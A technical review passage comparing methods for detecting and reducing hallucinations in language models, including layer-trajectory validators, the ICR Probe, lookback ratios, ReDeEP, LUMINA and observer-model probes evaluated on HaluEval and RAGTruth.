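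Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Phi-3, Llama 3 and Mistral each generated new answers to HaluEval prompts from all four tasks, and ChatGPT labelled the answers using the same context. The errors therefore arose naturally, but the validator is trained to predict ChatGPT's judgement, and the paper reports no check of these labels against human ones. The researchers trained a separate validator for each combination of task and model, using 80% of the prompts for training and 20% for testing.

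| Task | Answers labelled hallucinated | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 13–15% | 0.62–0.76 |
| General questions | 7–13% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Summarization | 40–50% | 0.58–0.63 |
| Dialogue | 40–52% | 0.52–0.58 |

On question answering, Qwen2.5 scores 0.76 and the other four models score between 0.62 and 0.68. On dialogue, where the model receives background knowledge along with the earlier turns, the average is 0.55, slightly above guessing.

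At the standard threshold of 0.5, the validator flags 88% of Llama 3's hallucinated summaries, but also 81% of the faithful ones. For Qwen2.5's dialogue replies, it flags only 16% of the hallucinated ones and 14% of the faithful ones. Its best result on summaries is with Gemma 2, where it flags 90% of the hallucinated ones and 57% of the faithful ones.

Jeong and colleagues attribute the weak results on summaries and dialogue partly to small, local errors. They also argue that these tasks are harder for the base models, which makes both the movement between layers and the labels less clear-cut.

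### Bursts and diffuse movement

The researchers describe a burst, in which step length, turning angle and update size all rise together within a narrow band of layers, and a diffuse pattern, in which smaller movements spread over many later layers. Hallucinations that the validator detects usually show a burst, while those it misses usually show the diffuse pattern, as do most faithful answers.

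A burst alone is poor evidence of hallucination, because it also appears in false alarms. In Llama 3's answers to the question-answering prompts, the burst falls at layer 21 in 62% of correct flags and 57% of false alarms. In dialogue, the burst pattern appears in 13% of Qwen2.5's hallucinated replies and 10% of its faithful ones. The difference is larger for Phi-3, at 47% and 36%. Of the Qwen2.5 summaries that the validator flagged, 43% were hallucinated, compared with 41% of all Qwen2.5 summaries.

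The patterns may also reflect the validator more than the language model. The researchers located the bursts by estimating how strongly each measurement affected the validator's score. In Gemma 2's dialogue replies, the pattern closely follows the validator's decisions: a burst appears in 46.8% of the hallucinated replies, exactly the share that the validator flags. A validator that takes the maximum over all tokens and layers also tends to depend on a single point, so some concentration would appear regardless of the language model's behavior.

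The layer where the burst appears varies by model. On question answering, it is one of the first layers for Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, but around layer 21 for Llama 3 and Mistral. With Phi-3, 99% of the correct flags are based on the first two tokens. That early, a token has had little chance to take in information from the source, so the validator may be responding to how an answer begins. *HalluSAE* (2026) instead measures an "energy" computed from a model's internal features. In a 42-layer Gemma model, this energy barely differed between hallucinated and factual samples in the early layers, but differed greatly in the late layers.

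Sharp turns also have other causes. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), the paths of three models bent by an average of 41 to 48 degrees on reasoning and analogy tasks, compared with 15 to 18 degrees when only the wording varied. A summary that combines two hurricane forecasts might therefore produce sharper turns than one that copies a sentence, even if it is faithful.

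### Rolling back and clamping one layer

Jeong and colleagues also use the validator to try to repair answers. Its highest-scoring point identifies a token and a layer. The method keeps the text up to that token, discards the rest and has the model write it again, while limiting the step length at that one layer:

λ = min(1, 1.05 · s(ref) / s)

p′ = Rp + λ(p(next) − Rp)

Here s(ref) is the median step length over up to 64 positions in the text that was kept. If a step is more than 5% longer than this, the method shortens it to the limit and keeps its direction. It then puts the new position back into the hidden state,

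h′ = h + U(p′ − p(next))

which leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, suppose s(ref) is 3. The limit is then 3.15, so λ is 3.15 / 4.47 = 0.70, and the token moves from (3, 4) to (4.41, 1.18) instead of (5, 0).

The paper describes this as clamping abnormally large steps, but the limit is only 5% above the median length of the reference steps, so it probably shortens many ordinary steps too. Rewriting at most doubles the number of tokens the model has to generate, if it has stored its earlier computations.

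The repair reduced the number of hallucinated answers by 17 to 49% on question answering, 6 to 27% on general questions, 1.7 to 6.8% on summarization and 5.6 to 21.3% on dialogue. The researchers applied it only to answers that ChatGPT had already labelled hallucinated, so the hallucination rate could only fall or stay the same, and any faithful rewrite counted as a success. In real use, the validator would have to choose which answers to rewrite. With Llama 3's summaries, it would send four out of five faithful ones to be rewritten, and the researchers did not test how many of those the repair would make unfaithful.

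Two controls help separate the effect of the clamp from the effect of a second attempt. In one, the model wrote a new continuation with no clamp. In the other, the researchers clamped a randomly chosen layer. The table gives the share of dialogue replies initially labelled hallucinated, and how many percentage points each method lowered it by.

| Model | Hallucinated at first | New continuation only | Clamp at random layer | Clamp at chosen layer |
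|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 50.95% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 2 | 39.95% | 3.40 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Phi-3 | 51.90% | 3.25 | 3.90 | 5.60 |
| Llama 3 | 43.60% | 4.30 | 5.50 | 9.30 |
| Mistral | 44.50% | 2.45 | 1.65 | 5.45 |

A second attempt alone accounts for 45 to 68% of the improvement on dialogue. Clamping the chosen layer reduces the rate by a further 1.1 to 5 percentage points. The choice of layer seems to matter, because clamping a random layer did worse than clamping the chosen one for every model, and worse than no clamp for three of the five.

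Some of these differences rest on few replies. The percentages are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests a test set of 2,000 replies, a fifth of HaluEval's 10,000 dialogue items. On that assumption, a second attempt corrected 35 of Qwen2.5's replies without the clamp and 57 with it. For Llama 3, the numbers would be 86 and 186, a much clearer gain. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

Dialogue gains more than summarization even though detection on dialogue is closest to chance. This experiment did not depend on detection, because ChatGPT's labels had already selected the answers and the validator only had to choose where to intervene. Dialogue replies were also easier to correct by any method. A second attempt alone removed 3 to 10% of the hallucinated replies, compared with 0.4 to 4% of the hallucinated summaries. Length is one likely reason, since a short reply may contain a single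 wrong name, whereas a summary still counts as hallucinated if any of its statements is wrong.

Other attempts to intervene inside a model have had different results. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested whether pushing hidden states along the direction found by a hallucination probe would make the output factual. The intervention corrected 0% of errors in all seven models tested, so a direction that helps to detect hallucinations need not control them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) uses a method closer to the clamp. It compares how each layer changes the provisional word probabilities with how the previous layer changed them, and skips layers that sharply reverse the direction of change.

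### The ICR Probe

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures movement differently, to determine whether a change in the hidden state comes mainly from attention to the context or from the feed-forward network, which it treats as a store of knowledge learned in training. ICR stands for "information contribution to residual stream", and the residual stream is the series of hidden states that each layer adds to.

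For token i at a given layer, let Δxᵢ be the change in its hidden state and xⱼ the hidden state of a token j in the context. The first step measures how far the change points towards each context token:

pⱼ = Δxᵢ · xⱼ / ‖xⱼ‖

A softmax, the same operation that turns word scores into probabilities, converts these values into a distribution called Proj. The attention weights, averaged over all heads, form a second distribution called Attn. The score measures how much the two differ over the 20 tokens that receive the most attention:

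ICR = JSD(Proj, Attn)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of two distributions P and Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose attention is divided between just two words of the hurricane article, with 0.9 on "nine" and 0.1 on "11", while the hidden state moves equally towards both. The distributions are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the score is 0.15. Zhang and colleagues read a low score as a sign that attention drove the change, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network did.

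They average the scores over all the tokens in an answer, which leaves one number per layer, and train a neural network on those numbers. The network has fewer than 16,000 parameters, compared with about 110,000 for SAPLMA, an earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell that classifies hidden states directly.

The tests used Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on four question sets: SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and the question-answering part of HaluEval. None involved summaries or dialogue. AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and the ICR Probe beat SAPLMA and the other methods in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. SAPLMA did better on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

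One experiment weakens the explanation based on attention and stored knowledge. When equal weights replaced the real attention weights on Gemma 2, the score measured only how evenly the change was spread over the context tokens. AUROC was still between 0.77 and 0.80, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full method, so most of the signal doesn't require a comparison with attention.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that their probe transfers well between datasets. On Gemma 2, its AUROC fell by an average of 8.6 points on datasets it was not trained on, compared with 10.2 for SAPLMA. The results for Llama 3 are less consistent: a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.75 on HotpotQA, but one trained on SQuAD reached only 0.57 on TriviaQA. All four datasets consist of questions with short answers, so even the good results do not show that the probe would work on other kinds of tasks.

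### A retest on summaries

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the same freshly generated answers from four newer Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The data includes RAGTruth prompts and XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The ICR Probe scored far lower than in the original study, and SAPLMA usually beat it.

| AUROC | ICR Probe, original study | ICR Probe, retest | SAPLMA, retest |
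|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.76–0.84 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.68–0.86 |
| SQuAD | 0.75–0.81 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.81–0.89 |
| HotpotQA | 0.79–0.84 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.70–0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.80 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.83–0.92 |
| RAGTruth | not tested | 0.53–0.60 | 0.70–0.78 |
| XSum summaries | not tested | 0.52–0.61 | 0.57–0.67 |

The lowest values in these ranges overstate how well the detectors work. The benchmark uses the test data to set whether a high detector score means "hallucinated" or "faithful", so no detector can fall below 0.5, and some of the values just above 0.5 may reflect chance alone.

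The benchmark differed from the original experiment in that it used a differently shaped network for the ICR Probe, trained it for 15 passes through the data instead of 50, and used a version of SQuAD that includes questions with no answer. Li, Fang and colleagues warn that their versions of the detectors may not match the original configurations. A poor implementation could explain much of the drop on question answering. But until someone runs the original code on these outputs, the only results for the ICR Probe on summaries are close to chance.

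### Whether movement adds anything to the states themselves

Some methods based on movement have much higher reported scores. Mir's *The Geometry of Truth* (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Marks and Tegmark, reports an AUROC of 0.96. Its method measures the distance between a text's representations at successive layers and compares the directions of successive changes. The tests used TruthfulQA and artificial pairs of true and false statements, but no summaries or dialogue. Before measuring movement, the method trains a projection that pulls factual examples towards a reference vector and pushes false ones away from it. This training may therefore create some of the difference between the paths of true and false statements, and the score does not show how much the original paths differed.

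There is also a mathematical reason for caution about movement as a separate source of information. For a linear probe with weights w,

w·(h(next) − h) = w·h(next) − w·h

so a probe that receives the hidden states of both layers can reproduce anything that a linear probe could learn from the difference between them. Lengths and angles are not linear, but they too are calculated from the same states. Measuring movement can still help if it puts the information into a form that is easier to learn from limited data, or that changes less from task to task. The small size of the ICR Probe and its transfer results on Gemma 2 are evidence for such a benefit, and the retest is evidence against it.

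The direct way to test this view is to run a movement-based detector and a good hidden-state probe on the same answers. Jeong and colleagues do not compare their validator with any other detector, so their results do not show whether flow signatures improve on a simple probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do compare their DRIFT probe, which uses differences between layers, with a version that receives only the hidden states.

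## The view that the sign is how far the model relied on the source

The ICR Probe was meant to tell whether each change in a hidden state came from attention to the context or from knowledge stored in the model. Other researchers have built whole detectors around that question, expecting unsupported statements when a model draws on its training, or continues from its own earlier words, instead of using the source. *The Map of Misbelief* argues that, in summarization, a model that does not attend to the input while writing a token is probably relying on prior expectations and is therefore more likely to hallucinate.

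### Matching summary words to the article

Marfurt and Henderson (2022) tested an early version of the idea on BART in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*. BART is an older summarization model with one network that reads the article and another that writes the summary while attending to it. When BART copies a phrase, its attention weights pair the summary words with the article words in order. Marfurt and Henderson counted a summary word as aligned if it matched one of the four article tokens that received the most attention. They then used neighbouring words to fill gaps in the alignment.

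An unaligned word may be an extrinsic hallucination. The researchers scored each unaligned word by the share of its sentence that was aligned and by BART's uncertainty when generating the word. Uncertainty was usually high only for the first word of an invented phrase, because the rest followed predictably. They therefore gave the whole phrase the score of its first word.

An aligned word can still be an intrinsic hallucination. BART wrote that Mike Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion in Ohio", but the adjectives describe the mansion as it is now, not as it was when Tyson lived there. To catch such errors, the researchers measured how strongly the reading network connected the passages that BART had combined, expecting weak connections where the combination was wrong.

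They tested the method on 150 sentences from CNN/DailyMail summaries, chosen because they were likely to contain errors. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The area was 0.344 for extrinsic errors, where guessing would score the base rate of about 0.12, but only 0.052 for intrinsic errors, where guessing would score about 0.03. The measure of connection between passages was almost useless, and they left it out of the final detector. Of the intrinsic errors, 57% were in aligned text, which BART had visibly taken from the article.

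### The lookback ratio

In Llama models, the source and the summary form a single sequence, and each head divides its attention between them. Chuang and colleagues compare the average attention per token on each side:

A(source) = total attention on the source / number of source tokens

A(new) = total attention on the new text / number of new tokens

lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new))

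Suppose the hurricane article has 800 tokens and the model has written 20 tokens of its summary. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the article and 0.4 on the summary averages 0.00075 per article token and 0.02 per summary token, so its ratio is 0.036. If the split shifts to 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.18. But the ratio also rises to 0.16 if the split stays at 0.6 and 0.4 and the summary grows to 100 tokens. The ratio therefore partly reflects how far into the summary the model is.

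Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, each of which gives one ratio per token. The detector, called Lookback Lens, averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and passes the averages to a linear classifier. Chuang and colleagues compared it with a classifier that used hidden states. In the table, marked spans are those GPT-4o had already labelled as faithful or hallucinated. The eight-token windows are more realistic because they can contain both kinds of text.

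| AUROC on CNN/DailyMail summaries | Lookback ratios | Hidden states, layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, trained on summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Marked spans, trained on question answering | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Windows, trained on summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Windows, trained on question answering | 0.661 | 0.577 |

With windows, hidden states did much better than the lookback ratio when the training data also consisted of summaries, but worse when it did not. The lookback ratio's score fell less on a new task, but 0.661 is still a weak result for the setting closest to real use.

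On some heads, the classifier also associated less attention to the source with faithful text. A detector trained on question answering reached 0.744 on marked spans in summaries using only the 100 strongest of these heads, and 0.754 using only the 100 strongest heads where more attention to the source went with faithful text. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the first group keeps a text consistent with what the model has already written. If so, a model needs to attend to its own words as well as to the source, and no single measure of reliance can capture both.

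The researchers then used the detector to guide Llama-2-7B as it wrote. At each step, the model produced eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector chose one. On XSum, this raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%. Using the hidden-state classifiers to choose gave no improvement, so having eight candidates does not by itself explain the gain. In the paper's example, the detector gave a low score to a continuation containing "$100m (£64m)", a sum that does not appear in the article.

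### ReDeEP's two scores

A model can attend to the right passage and still fail to use it. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, therefore compare what a head attended to with what the model wrote. For each head, they take the 10% of source tokens that received the most attention and average their final hidden states into a vector e. The external-context score is the cosine similarity between e and the final hidden state x of the response token:

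E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

The parametric-knowledge score is meant to capture what the model adds from its training. The researchers convert the hidden state into provisional word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

P = JSD(q(before), q(after))

A large P means that the feed-forward network changed the prediction substantially. The token's hallucination score combines the two,

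H = α · ΣP − β · ΣE

where the sums run over selected layers and heads, and α and β are positive weights. The score for a response is the average over its tokens. A second version of the method works on longer chunks of text and uses a separate model to compare their meanings.

For E, the researchers select copying heads, which tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. For P, they select feed-forward networks, mostly in later layers, whose scores were higher in hallucinated responses. In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher average external-context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones.

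To test whether these parts matter, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five selected feed-forward networks by ten. They then did the same to nearby heads and networks. Interfering with the selected parts changed the probability the model gave to truthful responses significantly more than interfering with the nearby ones.

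This shows that the selected parts help the model produce text faithful to its source, but not that their ordinary variation causes hallucinations. A tenfold increase is far outside normal operation, and the experiment measured the probability of existing responses without counting new errors. A second experiment comes closer to testing whether this variation causes hallucinations. While the model wrote, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever the hallucination score passed a threshold. Judged by GPT-4o, this reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent".

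The source score contributes more than the stored-knowledge score. In the token version on Llama-2-13B, the source score (E) alone had an AUROC of 0.804, the stored-knowledge score (P) alone had 0.721, and the two together reached 0.818. The choice of layers also fits the explanation poorly for Llama-3-8B, where the best settings used 30 of the 32 feed-forward networks rather than a few late layers that inject stored facts.

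### LUMINA's substitute document

ReDeEP needs a new choice of heads, layers and weights for each model and dataset. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) try to avoid these choices in *LUMINA*. They run the model over the finished response twice, first with the real source and then with a document from an unrelated example. If the model relied on the source for a token, its predictions at that point should differ between the two runs.

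To measure the change, they average the vectors of the possible next tokens, weighted by probability and scaled to length one. If m is this average, their source score simplifies to

E = ½ ‖m(real) − m(random)‖²

The stored-knowledge score measures how late the model settles on its prediction. Let p be the final probability of the most likely token, p(l) its provisional probability at layer l, and H(l) the entropy, or uncertainty, of the provisional prediction:

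R = Σ l · (1 − min(p(l)/p, 1)) / Σ (l/H(l))

If the final probability is 0.8 and layer 20 gives 0.2, that layer adds 20 × 0.75 = 15 to the top of the fraction. A layer that has already reached 0.8 adds nothing. Yeh and colleagues treat a high R as a sign that the model is adding its own knowledge. They give R and E equal weight, subtract E from R, and average the result over the response, so the detector needs no labelled training data.

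Unlike Sun and colleagues, they also checked whether the scores measure what their names suggest. E was higher when the model had a source than when it didn't, and higher for summaries than for question answering. R was higher without a source, and higher for business descriptions than for summaries. All four differences were statistically significant in all four models, but each test used more than 65,000 tokens, so even very small differences would be significant. The weakest result, for Mistral-7B, could correspond to a difference of only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

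### Results on summaries alone

The best-known RAGTruth figures for these methods are 0.824 for ReDeEP and 0.857 for LUMINA. Both come from responses by Llama-2-13B, the generator on which both methods did best. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* later broke down the results of ReDeEP's token version by task.

| AUROC by generator | ReDeEP, all tasks | LUMINA, all tasks | ReDeEP, summaries only |
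|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.577 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.857 | 0.534 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.745 | 0.559 |

On summaries, ReDeEP is barely better than guessing. The overall figures can be much higher because RAGTruth's business descriptions contain errors far more often than its summaries, so a detector does better overall if it gives the descriptions higher hallucination scores.

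Yeh and colleagues give no separate AUROC for summaries, but their error analysis suggests a similar weakness. GPT-5 classified 50 hallucinated responses that LUMINA had missed and attributed 64% of the misses to generally low scores on summaries. Most of a summary usually follows the article, so its average source score stays high even when one statement is wrong. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) reports that half of 1,350 RAGTruth answers from three models contained a hallucination, but only 7.6% of the individual concepts were hallucinated, and the share was lowest in summaries.

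LUMINA does much better on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, where its AUROCs range from 0.915 to 0.990. Its advantage on RAGTruth is less consistent. On Mistral-7B's responses it scored 0.769, slightly below the 0.780 of Focus, an older method based on the model's uncertainty about important words.

Newer detectors get more information from attention. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) trained a small detector on attention features from Qwen3-4B. The detector scored 0.877 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.769 when Qwen3-4B was asked to judge the responses itself, so the attention features contained information that the model's answers did not reflect well. But the newer and larger Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.909 by judging the text directly, without those features.

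### Right passage, wrong number

If hallucination is a failure to use the source, these detectors should be good at finding invented additions, such as the riverside location that Llama-2-13b gave The Wrestlers. They should struggle with the "11" in the hurricane summary, because that number came from the article. Marfurt and Henderson's results fit both predictions. So does an experiment by Sun and colleagues on hallucinated responses from Llama-2-7B. They identified the passage the model attended to most while writing the wrong words. GPT-4o judged that this passage contained the information needed to expose the error in 77.5% of cases. The exact figure is uncertain because GPT-4o also saw an explanation of the error, but it suggests that most of these errors happened after the model had attended to the right passage.

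Chuang and colleagues point out that all candidates for the next token share the same attention pattern. When the model chose between "nine" and "11" in the hurricane case, the lookback ratio was therefore the same for the right number and the wrong one. LUMINA's source score has the same limitation, because it compares the predictions before the model picks a token. Both methods can flag a step as risky, but neither can identify at that step which number is wrong.

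LUMINA's other score can give a wrong token a lower hallucination score than the right one. To allow for cases where the model writes a less likely token, Yeh and colleagues multiply R by that token's probability divided by the probability of the most likely one. Suppose the correct number, "nine", is the most likely token with a probability of 0.5, and the wrong number, "11", has a probability of 0.3. Writing "nine" leaves R unchanged, while writing "11" multiplies it by 0.6 and so lowers the hallucination score. Only the tokens after "11" could correct this.

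ReDeEP uses the hidden state at the written token, so the choice of "11" can affect its score. But the May forecast in the article also contains "11". If a copying head attended to that forecast, the written number would match the attended text, and the score would indicate good use of the source.

### Faithful words that need little from the source

Some faithful words depend very little on the document. Once the summary reads "13 to 19 named storms including six to nine", the next word is almost certainly "hurricanes". Replacing the article would barely change that prediction, so LUMINA would give the word a low source score. Words in a paraphrase can also score low, because after the first few, the rest may be predictable from ordinary English.

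*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traces each token back to the earlier text that most influenced it. It finds that linking words depend mostly on earlier words in the same sentence, while content words also depend on more distant context. Hallucinated words resemble linking words in this respect. A detector therefore has to account for the type of word it is scoring, because weak dependence on the source is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name.

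Averages can hide such differences. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) used attention to check clinical summaries. With HuatuoGPT-7B, a medical model, the average and highest attention scores worked about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77. With the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, only the highest score was clearly better than guessing. *AgenticSum* (2026), also on clinical summaries, treats attention as evidence that the model used the source, but separately checks whether the source supports each statement.

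GPT-5 also classified 50 responses that were labelled faithful but that LUMINA had scored as hallucinated. It attributed 24% of these false alarms to poor source documents, which often led the model to reply that it could not answer. Such a reply is faithful, but its wording comes from the model rather than from the documents. Another 32% seemed to be mislabelled by humans, so LUMINA may have been right about those. None of these studies measures how often an ordinary paraphrase causes a false alarm.

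### Whether "source or stored knowledge" is the right division

The "11" came from the article, not from stored knowledge. A large change in a feed-forward network, or a prediction that settles late, does not necessarily mean that the model recalled a fact from training, because working out which of two forecasts is current could produce the same pattern.

*TPA* (2025) questions the two-way division. It splits the probability of each token the model writes among seven contributors, including the user's question, the retrieved documents, the text written so far and the feed-forward networks. It groups the results by part of speech, so that a detector can learn a different normal pattern for nouns than for linking words.

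Testing any such division requires examples in which researchers know where each statement came from. They usually give a model a source that contradicts what it learned in training and see which version it repeats. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this also tests how the model resolves a conflict, and most summaries involve no such conflict. The paper found no large, controlled dataset that cleanly separates the use of stored knowledge from the use of a source.

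## Whether the writing model's own states are needed

Many of the detectors described so far use the hidden states or attention of the model that wrote the text. That makes sense if these signals contain information about the model's errors that another model couldn't get from the text, such as whether it gave "nine" and "11" similar probabilities. But a hallucination, as defined here, is a mismatch between two texts, and any model can process both. If the hidden states of a model that only reads the texts separate faithful from hallucinated summaries equally well, a probe can work by detecting how the summary compares with its source, even if the writing model has no internal record of its mistake.

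The question also matters in practice because outsiders cannot access the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-4. They have to check these models' output with a text-only detector or an observer model.

The information that could be private to a generator is fairly limited. Its hidden states depend on the text so far and on its weights, and an observer can have the same text. The observer lacks only the weights, which determine what that particular model retained from training and how close it came to producing another word.

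### An observer on made-up details

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, July 2025) was an early test of observers, models given finished texts that they had not written. Most of the observers came from Google's Gemma 2 family. The observer processes an article followed by a summary, and a linear probe classifies its hidden state at the full stop that ends the last sentence. Attention can bring information from the whole article and summary to that point.

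A GPT-4.1 model wrote the synthetic errors. It received a CNN/DailyMail article, a correct summary and one sentence of the summary to replace, and was told to write a new sentence with "a made up factual detail" that the article did not contain. It also wrote faithful replacements under a second set of instructions. Because the same kind of model wrote both kinds of sentence, the probe could not succeed merely by distinguishing human from machine writing.

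The researchers also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 examples based on short stories. The first sentence of each story states a fact, the middle is about other things, and the last sentence is either consistent with the fact or contradicts it. In one story, Jack has been bald for ten years. He waters his herbs, cycles round the neighbourhood, volunteers at a literacy programme, and then goes to the barber for either scalp oil or a haircut.

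With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as observer, the probe reached an F1 of 0.98 on the news summaries but only 0.70 on the stories, or 0.75 in a second comparison in the paper. If half the endings are contradictions, as the design implies, flagging every ending would score 0.67. With the 27-billion-parameter model as observer, the probe reached 0.84 on the stories.

The kind of error probably explains much of this gap. A made-up detail usually brings in a name, number or event that is new to the text, and a detector can notice that without working out what the article says. Measuring how many of the summary's words and phrases were missing from the article gave an F1 of 0.78 on CNN/DailyMail. On the stories, the same measure scored 0.66, no better than flagging everything. "Haircut" is an ordinary word after "barber shop", and the sentence is wrong only because of something stated many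 sentences earlier. To detect the error, a model has to connect the two sentences and make the inference about baldness, which may be why the larger observer did better.

A separate analysis by O'Neill and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a classifier on 35 hand-designed measurements and checked which ones it relied on. The classifier relied much less on new names and new three-word sequences for the stories than for the news summaries, and more on attention to the most relevant part of the source.

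The paper says it studies intrinsic hallucinations and does not test extrinsic ones, but by the definitions used here, details absent from the article are extrinsic. The 0.98 result therefore mainly concerns additions, and the "11" in the hurricane summary is more like Jack's haircut. The researchers also warn that manufactured errors may contain patterns that natural ones lack. This is a serious concern because CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on manufactured errors did poorly on real ones. The probe transferred between CNN/DailyMail and XSum with almost no loss in performance, but the same method produced the errors in both datasets.

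### Steering with the observer's direction

O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether the direction their probe had learned affects what a model writes. They took the probe's weights w for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, scaled them to length one, and added a multiple of the result to the model's own hidden state at layer 10:

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

They did this once, at the start of each summary, and had the model write 128 summaries for each value of α. GPT-4.1 judged whether the summaries contained hallucinations, and a text-matching program measured how often they repeated text.

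| Steering strength α | Hallucination rate | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 0.86 | below 0.05 |
| −60 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The direction clearly has an effect, but the lower hallucination rate comes with very repetitive text. A summary that keeps repeating a phrase makes few new claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. When the researchers ran a probe over a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were also repetitive. The direction may therefore partly separate repeated material from new material, rather than supported claims from unsupported ones.

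Still, the researchers learned this direction from sentences GPT-4.1 had written, and the direction changed what Gemma wrote. This suggests that a model uses some of the same internal directions for reading as for writing. It does not show that Gemma's internal states reflect its own errors. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction learned from supplied answers was no use for detecting errors in answers the model wrote itself.

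### An observer on real errors

In October 2026, Rathmayr and colleagues tested observers on the organic errors in RAGTruth. Their observers were three sizes of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The observer processes the source, the question and the finished response in one pass and writes nothing. The method then averages the hidden states of the n response tokens at one layer:

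h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

It leaves out the source tokens because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same article share them. It then rescales each number in h̄ to a common range and reduces the thousands of numbers to 512 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Logistic regression turns these 512 numbers into a probability. Every step before the final logistic function is linear, so the probe amounts to a single weighted sum of the numbers in h̄.

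The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses, each labelled 1 if annotators had marked any span in it. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, averaging over tokens gave an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.803, compared with 0.632 to 0.703 for the second-last token alone. The best layers were just past the middle of each model, and using the last layer instead lowered the AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078.

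The reduction to 512 numbers limits how closely the probe can fit its training data. Without it, AUROC on the test data was only 0.786 to 0.851, and the largest observer did worse than the smallest. A stronger penalty on large weights worked slightly better than the reduction, at 0.886 to 0.900, so some limit is important, but it doesn't have to be the reduction.

The table compares the probes with LettuceDetect, a text-only detector. It is a much smaller model fine-tuned on RAGTruth to mark unsupported spans.

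| AUROC on RAGTruth's test responses | Probes on four observers | LettuceDetect |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.879–0.894 | 0.864 |
| Business descriptions | 0.861–0.880 | 0.897 |
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.855 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.746 |

The largest observer's overall AUROC of 0.894 is higher than its score on any single task, again because error rates differ between tasks. There is a wider dispute about what overall RAGTruth scores measure. On summaries, the hardest task for every observer, the best observer beat the text-only detector by 0.092.

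The two kinds of detector also work well together. Rathmayr and colleagues blended their scores:

score = 0.45 · (text-only score) + 0.55 · (probe score)

With the 14-billion-parameter observer, the blend reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe and 0.864 for the text-only detector. The researchers chose the blend's weights using the test data, but equal weights give almost the same AUROC. F1 depends more on the weights. It was 0.820 with the chosen weights and 0.804 with equal weights, compared with 0.792 for the text-only detector alone. The blend's higher AUROC means the observer's hidden states contain useful information that the text-only detector misses, even though the probe and the detector learned from the same annotations.

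O'Neill and colleagues probed an observer, a separate model that did not generate the response, 15 months before Rathmayr and colleagues, who write that they know of no earlier work that does this. Singh, Paudel and Roy (May 2026) also used observers on RAGTruth, in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. Their seven models ranged from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and the best AUROC for each fell between 0.814 and 0.837, so observer size made little difference. However, their detector also received the score of a separate text-only checker, so its results do not come from internal signals alone. Rathmayr and colleagues' newer contribution is a plain linear probe on human-labelled errors, with careful tests of what happens when the generator changes.

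### New generators and new datasets

To test whether the probe must be trained on a generator's responses to work on them, the researchers retrained it without one of the six generators and tested it on that generator's responses. In the strictest version, they also excluded the test prompts from the training data. AUROC changed by an average of −0.003, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual generators.

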